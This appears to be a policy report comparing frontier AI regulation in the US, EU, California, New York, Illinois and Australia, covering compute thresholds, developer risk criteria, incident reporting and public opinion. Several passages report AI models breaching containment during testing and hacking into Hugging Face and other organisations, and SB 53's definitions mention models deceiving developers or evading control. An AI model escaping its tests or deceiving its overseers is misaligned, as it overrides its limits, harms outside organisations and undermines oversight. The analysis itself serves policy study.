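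None of the terms reported in these articles gives the government a new test, sets a threshold or makes a release depend on the result of an audit, so the accord seems to leave the review under Executive Order 14409 unchanged. External audits could still be useful, because an outsider may report a fault that the company's own staff would prefer to ignore. But auditors need a standard to judge a company against, and if each company writes its own, a clean audit will show only that the company met its own standard, which could be lax.

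### National security first

The order's hacking tests reflect a judgement about which harms matter most. Under the order's wording, a model with mediocre hacking ability would not be covered even if it could guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus. The leaked definition refers to national security risks in general, so the framework may be broader, and CAISI can look for other dangers under its own agreements. The order's review does not cover discrimination, emotional dependence or job losses.

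Starting with hacking is defensible because the danger was already visible in Mythos Preview, the government has rare expertise in the field, and an attack on a hospital or a water supply could hurt people who have never used AI. But a test of hacking ability does not measure whether a model will attack anyone without being told to. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own. Two models could get the same score on the NSA's tests even if one was much more likely to attack without being told to.

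### Voluntary submission

Under the order, companies submit models voluntarily and can release them after 30 days unless they agree to wait, so the burden is on the government to find a problem in time. In June the burden was on Anthropic, which had to improve its security before its models could return. The government used these opposite defaults within ten days and has not explained when each applies.

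Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and wrote, in a post that Forlini quotes, that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Voluntary rules can work if customers and journalists can see who is following them, but the public has no way to know whether a company has skipped this review. Secrecy would matter less if an inspector enforced the rules, but the order provides no penalty for skipping the review.

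### The cost of delay

The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises that the best and most secure technology will be "deployed rapidly". The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race" that "we intend to win". On this view, every week of testing slows the US in that race, even if the testers find a problem. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned after the June interventions that limits on release could slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese competitors.

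Rivalry with China makes it worse to hold back a harmless model. If competition makes a needless delay twice as bad, an adviser who considered a harmful release 99 times as bad as such a delay now considers it 49.5 times as bad. The probability of harm at which the adviser would recommend holding a model back then rises from 1% to about 2%.

The length of the review matters for the same reason. AISI found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If rivals keep working during the review, a 30-day wait uses up about 14% to 25% of that lead, while the 90 days in the May draft would have used up about 40% to 75%. These figures exaggerate the loss, because a company can keep developing its next model while the government examines this one. But they help explain why the people who worry most about China fought over the number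 of days.

The thirty-day limit also restricts how much evidence reviewers can gather. Expert testing in AISI's pilot scheme could take several weeks, so an American reviewer who found something surprising in the third week might have to give an incomplete answer or ask for more time, which the company could refuse. The order sets no minimum length for the next stage, when trusted partners can use the model to repair their systems. A developer in a hurry could make that stage very short, although it may protect the public more than any other part of the review.

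## The European Union: a compute line and developers' own criteria for acceptable risk

The European threshold is public, unlike the American threshold for reviewing a model, which is secret. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger that comes with the most capable models and is large enough to affect health, safety or society across the EU.

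This threshold only determines which developers have extra duties. The Act contains no figure for how much risk is too much. Developers write their own criteria for that, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, judges whether the criteria are good enough.

### Counting to 10^25

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The developer must then meet the Act's safety duties, which include keeping the model secure. Because the presumption can be wrong in either direction, a developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply these duties to a model below the line whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

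The usual estimate of training compute uses the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

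6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations.

The exact product is 9.96 × 10^24, just below the line, and training on another 34 billion tokens would take the model over it. A model half as large would reach the line with twice as much text.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also describes how to estimate training compute from hardware. The method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the training time. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach the line in 29 days. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

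Deciding what to count is harder. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters, with some exclusions. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training that improved its reasoning. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^24 operations on its main run and spent the same share of its total on later training would finish at about 1.06 × 10^25. It would have the safety duties only if the later training counts.

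### What compute misses

Compute is easy to forecast, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model, for instance against a cloud company's records. A compute line also spares small firms, because reaching it costs tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate the European Commission quotes. And models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

The link between training compute and capability is weakening. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Many models also solve harder problems by using more compute when they answer, which isn't included in the threshold. And compute predicts average performance much better than performance on any single task, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

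Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure this, because some risks, such as those from bias, grow as more people use a model. A small model that screened job applicants for half of Europe's employers could do more harm through a slight bias than a much larger model with few users. The Commission may already consider the number of users when it adds a model below the compute line to the systemic-risk category.

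### Whether to raise the line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the line to 10^26 operations, the figure California uses, and reviewing it twice a year. They think the present line captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would prefer regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

They acknowledge reasons to move the line in either direction. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities now need less compute. There are also two reasons to raise it: society may learn to defend itself against an ability that once seemed alarming, and a regulator can examine only a limited number of models.

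Whether a regulator should keep older models on its list depends on the purpose of the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model can fall outside the definition because its rivals have improved. But if it could help a novice make a weapon last year, it probably still can. A regulator concerned about that danger should keep the model on the list, while one that mainly wants early warning of new abilities can remove it. Limited staff is a reasonable argument for a shorter list, since a small team that examines a hundred models badly may miss the dangerous one, but it doesn't show that the models left off are safe.

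A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated too. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, and a threshold of 10^26 would then be as far behind the leading models as the old one was before the change.

The Commission can move the compute line without a new act of Parliament, but in July 2026 it was still at 10^25. The scientific panel that advises the AI Office may give its opinion on which models the rules should cover. When its members planned their first work in November, they discussed evaluations and several kinds of danger, but the areas the Commission listed did not include the compute line.

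### How the Code handles acceptable risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers above the line to meet their duties. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but the duties are mandatory, so a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

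| Step | What the developer does | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identify systemic risks | Covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and looks for others | Which other harms are large enough to include |
| Define acceptance criteria | Sets measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, and decides which are acceptable | How much risk is tolerable |
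| Add a safety margin | Leaves room for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail | How much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay |
| Decide whether to proceed | Goes ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable, and otherwise adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back | Whether the evidence is sufficient |
| Report to the AI Office | Sends a Model Report before putting the model on the market | How to justify the decision |

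Developers have to set the tiers in advance, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers critical. The law firm BCLP notes that developers must also review their whole framework at least once a year. Developers could use this review to loosen a tier that their next model is about to reach, so the AI Office needs to compare versions of the framework.

Suppose a developer considers a model unacceptable once it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If attackers could raise the model's score by about ten percentage points by improving the software around it, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in one test, the developer should leave a safety margin and set its limit at 40%. The limit should be lower still if the developer also worries that its safeguards may fail.

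The Code allows less testing for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. METR (2025) gives such models a separate section in a template for developers to fill in. Reduced testing saves work on minor updates, but it makes the earlier model the baseline, so a mistake in that model's assessment can carry over to later models.

### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI had published criteria of this kind in April 2025, three months before the Code, in its Preparedness Framework. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For biological and chemical weapons it set two capability thresholds:

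- A model has "High" capability if it can give meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat. OpenAI would release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.
- A model has "Critical" capability if it can help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI would then require safeguards during development as well.

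The first threshold compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is stricter than the previous model or today's internet because it does not rise as AI improves. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully.

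These criteria are clear about which abilities matter but vague about how much risk is acceptable. They rely on the word "sufficiently" and include no maximum acceptable probability that thousands of people die once the safeguards are in place.

### Who judges the criteria

The AI Office can challenge a developer's criteria, but the developer does not need its approval before releasing a model. For example, one company might refuse to release any model that helps novices make a known virus, while another refuses only if the model can design a new one. Only the second company would release a model that helps novices make a known virus but cannot design a new one. Each company could defend its criteria in its report. To reject the second company's criteria, the AI Office would have to decide that they tolerate too much risk, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a numerical limit on which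 to base that decision.

There is a case for starting this way, because developers know their models best and the Commission had no better figure to impose. Unlike the American order, the arrangement also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But letting companies alone set thresholds was the least popular proposal among the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed. The European system improves on that only if the AI Office is willing to reject the criteria developers propose.

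The Code is also meant to create checks inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, which means checking that the others do their jobs. The people assigned these responsibilities must get enough money, staff, information and computing power. Such arrangements are common in other safety-critical industries. They help much more when a company breaks its own rules than when those rules are lax.

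### The scientific panel

The AI Office takes scientific advice from a panel of 60 experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, most work at universities and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The panel chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Board, which represents national governments, and the Advisory Forum, which includes industry and civil society, advise on the Act more broadly.

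The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if everyone takes part. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, ask for changes or bring it under the systemic-risk rules. An alert can therefore lead the Commission to act on a dangerous model that used too little compute to reach the Act's threshold.

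A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. The panel itself cannot restrict a model.

In the summer of 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was relying on such alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, two months before those powers began.

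The conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover ties to companies. Members may not have conflicts involving AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of interests. They serve in a personal capacity and, according to the European Commission (2025), cannot delegate their work. The Commission can replace a member who no longer meets the independence requirements.

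These rules do not cover panel members' loyalty to their own earlier work. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung are on the panel and helped lead the drafting of the Code. Their knowledge is valuable and they are only three of 60 members, but the AI Office should give more weight to the other members' views on whether the Code works.

The Commission selected members for their technical expertise and also considered nationality and gender. Their expertise qualifies them to judge whether a hacking test is sound, but not to speak for the public on how much risk is tolerable.

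### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission insists that these powers are sufficient (AFP, 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

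The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Mätzler contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

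Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). In October the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel about this and similar incidents, and panel members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and say whether it affected the EU and what they had changed since.

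The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Code calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life. If the exemption applies, a company could face stricter duties for a chatbot on sale than for a stronger model that attacks outsiders from its laboratory.

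By late November the reported enforcement steps were requests for information, with no fine or restriction. That is a normal start for a regulator with four months of powers, and Britain's institute has no legal right to demand such information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described complaints about slow and under-resourced enforcement. In November several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, objecting that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Building that capacity would be hard with 36 people, but without it the AI Office can check only whether a developer's report is consistent.

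The EU has amended the Act. The changes that 高 describes do not affect the compute line or the duties of frontier developers. They postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Whether people share the Act's categories

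A separate part of the Act sorts AI systems by purpose and sets the rules for high-risk uses. That part bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as software that infers students' emotions in class. High-risk systems, such as software that grades exams, must meet certain requirements. Most others, such as a tool that summarises books, count as minimal risk and have few or no obligations.

*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people draw the same distinctions as the Act. The study analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, recruited through online panels with quotas for age and gender. Each participant read descriptions of four AI systems, drawn at random from a set of 48: 12 that the Act treats as minimal risk, 26 as high risk and 10 as unacceptable. For each system, participants rated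 the risk to 13 rights and values, such as safety, equality and democracy, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme), then chose whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

Participants mostly gave moderate risk ratings, with averages across all the systems ranging from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data. Banned systems scored higher than minimal-risk ones on most measures, but the largest gap, on personal liberty, was only 0.67 points. For 10 of the 13 rights and values, the study found no statistically significant difference between banned and high-risk systems.

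Large majorities wanted all three categories regulated, and few participants wanted bans. Even for the prohibited systems that drew the most opposition, only about one participant in four chose a ban. About 118 people rated each system, so that share has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Participants rated the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, as about equally important for every category. Answers differed little between countries.

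The respondents therefore disagreed with the Act in two ways: they wanted rules for systems that it leaves mostly unregulated, and they would have allowed systems that it bans, subject to rules. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want a minimum standard for all AI, much as EU privacy law applies to all processing of personal data. The results of an earlier official consultation, in 2020, are consistent with this. Of the citizens who responded, 39% agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk AI, compared with 55% of businesses, though these respondents had chosen to take part.

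Another explanation is that participants could not easily tell the systems apart. A one-line description leaves out who uses a system and what happens when it fails, and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale. "Regulated in some way" is also easy to accept because it covers everything from a label to rules strict enough to amount to a ban. The researchers kept their descriptions neutral, so participants did not read about the harms that led legislators to prohibit some systems. The responses are therefore fairly good evidence that people want some rules for every system, but weak evidence that they oppose particular bans.

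The study deliberately left out the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its questions were about particular uses, but one frontier model could summarise a book, grade an exam and help someone attack a hospital's network. The results cannot show whether 10^25 is the right line or whether people would accept OpenAI's criteria. People who were reluctant to ban a particular use could still support delaying a model that might kill thousands.

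Support for a minimum standard is easier to apply to the Act, though only tentatively. The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, with some exceptions for open models, but it imposes safety duties only for models with systemic risk. People who want basic safety rules even for an email assistant might also want some for models below the compute line. To find out how much risk they would tolerate from models above it, researchers would have to describe a specific harm, its likelihood and the benefits of release, and ask whether the model should be released.

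## California: from an expert report to a law with numbers in it

Like the EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. But it defines catastrophe numerically, as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The state passed the law after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of academics for advice.

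### The veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required frontier AI companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required them to have a way to shut their models down and to undergo a yearly outside audit.

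Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contains two main objections. The bill covered models based on the cost and amount of computation needed to train them, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Its standards also did not depend on how people use a model, so strict requirements would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

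Eight Californian members of Congress had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". That is a good reason for a veto only if a needless law is worse than a late one.

### Lessons from tobacco, oil and seat belts

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three of them led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

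In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on companies' expertise but have outsiders check their claims. The group did not argue for or against any bill, and it proposed no level of acceptable risk. It also left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres.

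Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, but there was not much for dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The group replied that evidence can include predictions, simulations and the history of other industries. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm.

The report's historical examples begin with the internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program got out of control and infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, but by then the insecure design was hard to change. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that cast doubt on the harm. Oil companies forecast global warming quite accurately but told the public that the science was uncertain. As a positive example, the United States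 has required seat belts in new cars since 1968 without making its carmakers less competitive.

These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know and that early mistakes can be expensive to fix. They are weaker evidence about how much regulation AI needs, because the danger turned out to be real in every case. The group did not examine any technology that people had feared without good reason, so its history shows the harm of acting too late much better than the harm of a needless rule. Some people who commented on the draft thought AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco companies had been. Bommasani and colleagues said they weren't suggesting that the motives were the same.

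### The advice

The group mainly advised that each threshold should fit its purpose. A state that wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount. One that wants to prevent misuse can use the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and one concerned about disruption across society can use a model's number of users. The group also advised considering how early a developer can know that a rule applies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

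Compute does well on all three, but Bommasani and colleagues, like Koessler and colleagues, would use it only as a first filter, if at all. Bommasani's group found test results and actual impact more promising, but thought it unclear which tests were trustworthy enough. They warned against using ordinary measures of company size, because a fairly small firm such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model.

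The group also wanted more disclosure. In a 2024 index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risk and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use. The group favoured having independent testers check what companies disclose. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such research, so the group supported legal protection for people who do it in the public interest.

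The group suggested requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised the state to start with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and to widen the list with experience.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft from March 2025. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments. Everyone who discussed compute thresholds agreed that they had serious flaws, but some considered them necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. In the final version the group criticised relying on compute alone more strongly, put more emphasis on starting incident reporting narrowly and paid more attention to models that companies use internally. A few commenters had raised red lines, but the group recommended none. It had invited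 comments from "a wide range of experts", so this consultation, like the OECD's, shows little about what the general public would accept.

### From the advice to SB 53

Within weeks of the report, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to a new bill, SB 53, that drew on the group's recommendations. He did so in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.

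The text of the law is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. It follows the advice closely in some places and loosely in others:

| Subject | The working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | At most a first filter | Applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Outside testing | Legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but need not hire any |
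| Disclosure | Training data, safety, security, testing and effects in use | A published safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions allowed |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days, and members of the public may report |
| Updating thresholds | Allow for new numbers and new measures | Yearly recommendations to the legislature, starting by January 2027 |

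The compute line is ten times higher than the EU's, and the law says explicitly that later training counts towards it.

The second threshold is $500 million of yearly revenue. Only these developers with revenue above it must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but is not subject to the law's civil penalties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies are above both thresholds.

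The revenue threshold seems to go against the group's warning about company size, but it fits the group's main advice, because sparing smaller companies was one of the legislature's stated aims. It is harder to reconcile with Newsom's veto, since he had objected to a bill that covered only the largest models, then signed one that did the same. The best defence of his change of mind is that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers disclosure than when it triggers audits and a compulsory off switch.

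SB 53 gives the state no power to delay or stop a release. Large developers choose the capability thresholds in their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow them. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A company could in principle comply with the law by publishing a lax threshold and following it.

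### Fifty people or a billion dollars

For a risk to be catastrophic under SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft
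- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a city's ambulance dispatch system, and 60 people die or are seriously injured because help comes late. This meets the definition because it is a single incident, a cyberattack, with more than 50 victims.

Suppose unsupervised agents spend a year tricking 100,000 pensioners out of $20,000 each, in separate scams. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the law's $1 billion figure, and theft by deception is on the list. But each scam takes only $20,000, so the harm falls outside the definition unless a court treats the whole campaign as one incident.

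An earlier draft would probably have covered the scams. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft counted damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but required more than 100 victims instead of 50. The legislature therefore widened the definition for sudden disasters and narrowed it for harm that builds up. Neither version would usually cover harms such as biased hiring or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

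There are good reasons to treat sudden disasters separately. A government can respond to a slow harm while it is happening, and laws against fraud and discrimination already cover some other harms. But slow harms can also be larger, and a scam does no less damage to its victim when the total losses build up gradually across many people.

The figures of 50 victims and $1 billion in damage also imply that one victim is equivalent to $20 million of damage, twice as much as in the earlier draft. Legislators may not have intended this equivalence, and the law treats a death and a serious injury alike.

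The law defines its baseline more clearly than most company frameworks do. It excludes harm from information that people could already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This avoids the gradual rise in risk that Ziosi and colleagues called a "boiling frog" dynamic.

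SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the size of a catastrophe but not for its likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two companies could each estimate a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster with 60 deaths and disagree about whether that risk is material. The yearly review will not settle this, because it does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. It requires the Department of Technology to consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, using criteria very close to the working group's three practical considerations.

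### The hack that nobody had to report

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. At a hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena object that a government often needs a report before it can tell whether an incident meets such conditions.

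They are right that this is the wrong way round. A short report takes little effort to submit, so a false alarm does little harm, while a missed warning could do a great deal. The threshold for reporting an incident should therefore be much lower than the threshold for holding back a model. The working group sensibly advised starting with a narrow list, but a list that leaves out an AI system breaking into another company is too narrow.

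OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Even when a company files a report, the public can't obtain it through a records request (CalMatters, 2025). The state will instead publish yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027.

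Several members of the working group now want changes as well. In November 2026 Singer, Cuéllar and their co-authors wrote in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) that California needs to get enough information about serious incidents, strengthen outside assessment and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic and another co-author to the Office of Emergency Services. These moves show that companies and governments recruit from the same small pool of experts, but they do not discredit the advice.

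### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident as California, so the Hugging Face hack might not have been reportable under them either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends this approach as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

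New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The earlier New York bill also had a narrower test of responsibility for harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Rare disasters would rarely meet that test, since few people would call a 5% chance probable.

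Illinois goes further than the others on testing. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law doesn't require them. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

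The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows what voluntary access can leave out. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but it let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done over only 18 days. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have insisted on both.

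### What Californians thought

The working group cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI and 17% were pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. The worried and pessimistic respondents had a clear lead, 48% to 38%, though Bommasani and colleagues describe their group as slightly larger. Respondents were still enthusiastic about what AI could do for science and health care.

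The survey measured feelings about AI, not support for a law. People who worry about AI may still oppose a law because they distrust state regulators more than they distrust AI, and some who are excited about it may want audits. The survey also can't show whether Californians would set the threshold for a catastrophe at five, 50 or 500 victims.

A poll about a particular bill would come closer, but the answers could depend heavily on how the question described the bill. SB 1047 would have required outside audits of companies whose products might cause mass deaths. It would also have created a new state board to oversee one of California's most successful industries. Both descriptions are accurate, but polls using different ones would probably find different levels of support.

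Opinion can also change once people have lived with a rule. Few people now object to wearing a seat belt, but in a 1984 poll that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring it, 16 years after belts had become standard in new cars.

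## Australia: a survey of how safe the public expects AI to be

In 2025 researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians how safe AI should be, a question the Californian survey had not asked. Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and wrote that experts consider it at least 4,000 times riskier than that.

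The respondents supplied only the first of these numbers. The second rests on forecasts that other people made in 2022.

### What the respondents said

These are the main results that Noetel reports:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety standard | 94% expect AI to match or beat commercial aviation |
| Technology companies | 23% trust them to ensure that AI is safe |
| Government regulation | 74% fear too little, 26% fear too much |
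| Pace of regulation | 83% think it already lags behind the technology |
| Government's priority | 72% chose managing risks over driving innovation |
| A ten-year delay to advanced AI that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would refuse |

About nine in ten also said that mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would increase their trust in AI. Noetel gives no figure for trust in the government, but 74% expect it to regulate too little, which suggests that many doubt its resolve.

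A random sample of 933 people would give the 94% figure a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, but the article doesn't describe how the researchers found their respondents. For an earlier round in 2024, they used a commercial online panel with quotas for gender, age and state, and adjusted the results to match the census. People who join such panels may differ from other Australians in ways the census doesn't measure. Even if that had inflated the figure by ten points, 84% of Australians would still want aviation-grade safety.

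The wording of the questions matters more. Respondents had to say whether they feared too much regulation or too little, even if they had no strong view. The article does not give the exact wording of the aviation question, so readers can't tell from it whether respondents saw an actual death rate or only the words "commercial aviation". It also doesn't give the order of the questions. Someone who has just read about biological weapons and nuclear strikes will probably ask for a stricter standard than someone who has just read about medical research.

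The answers are also about a year old. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025, months before AI agents began breaking into real organisations.

### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million and the number of deaths at about 150 a year. These figures are consistent if passengers make about 4.5 billion journeys a year.

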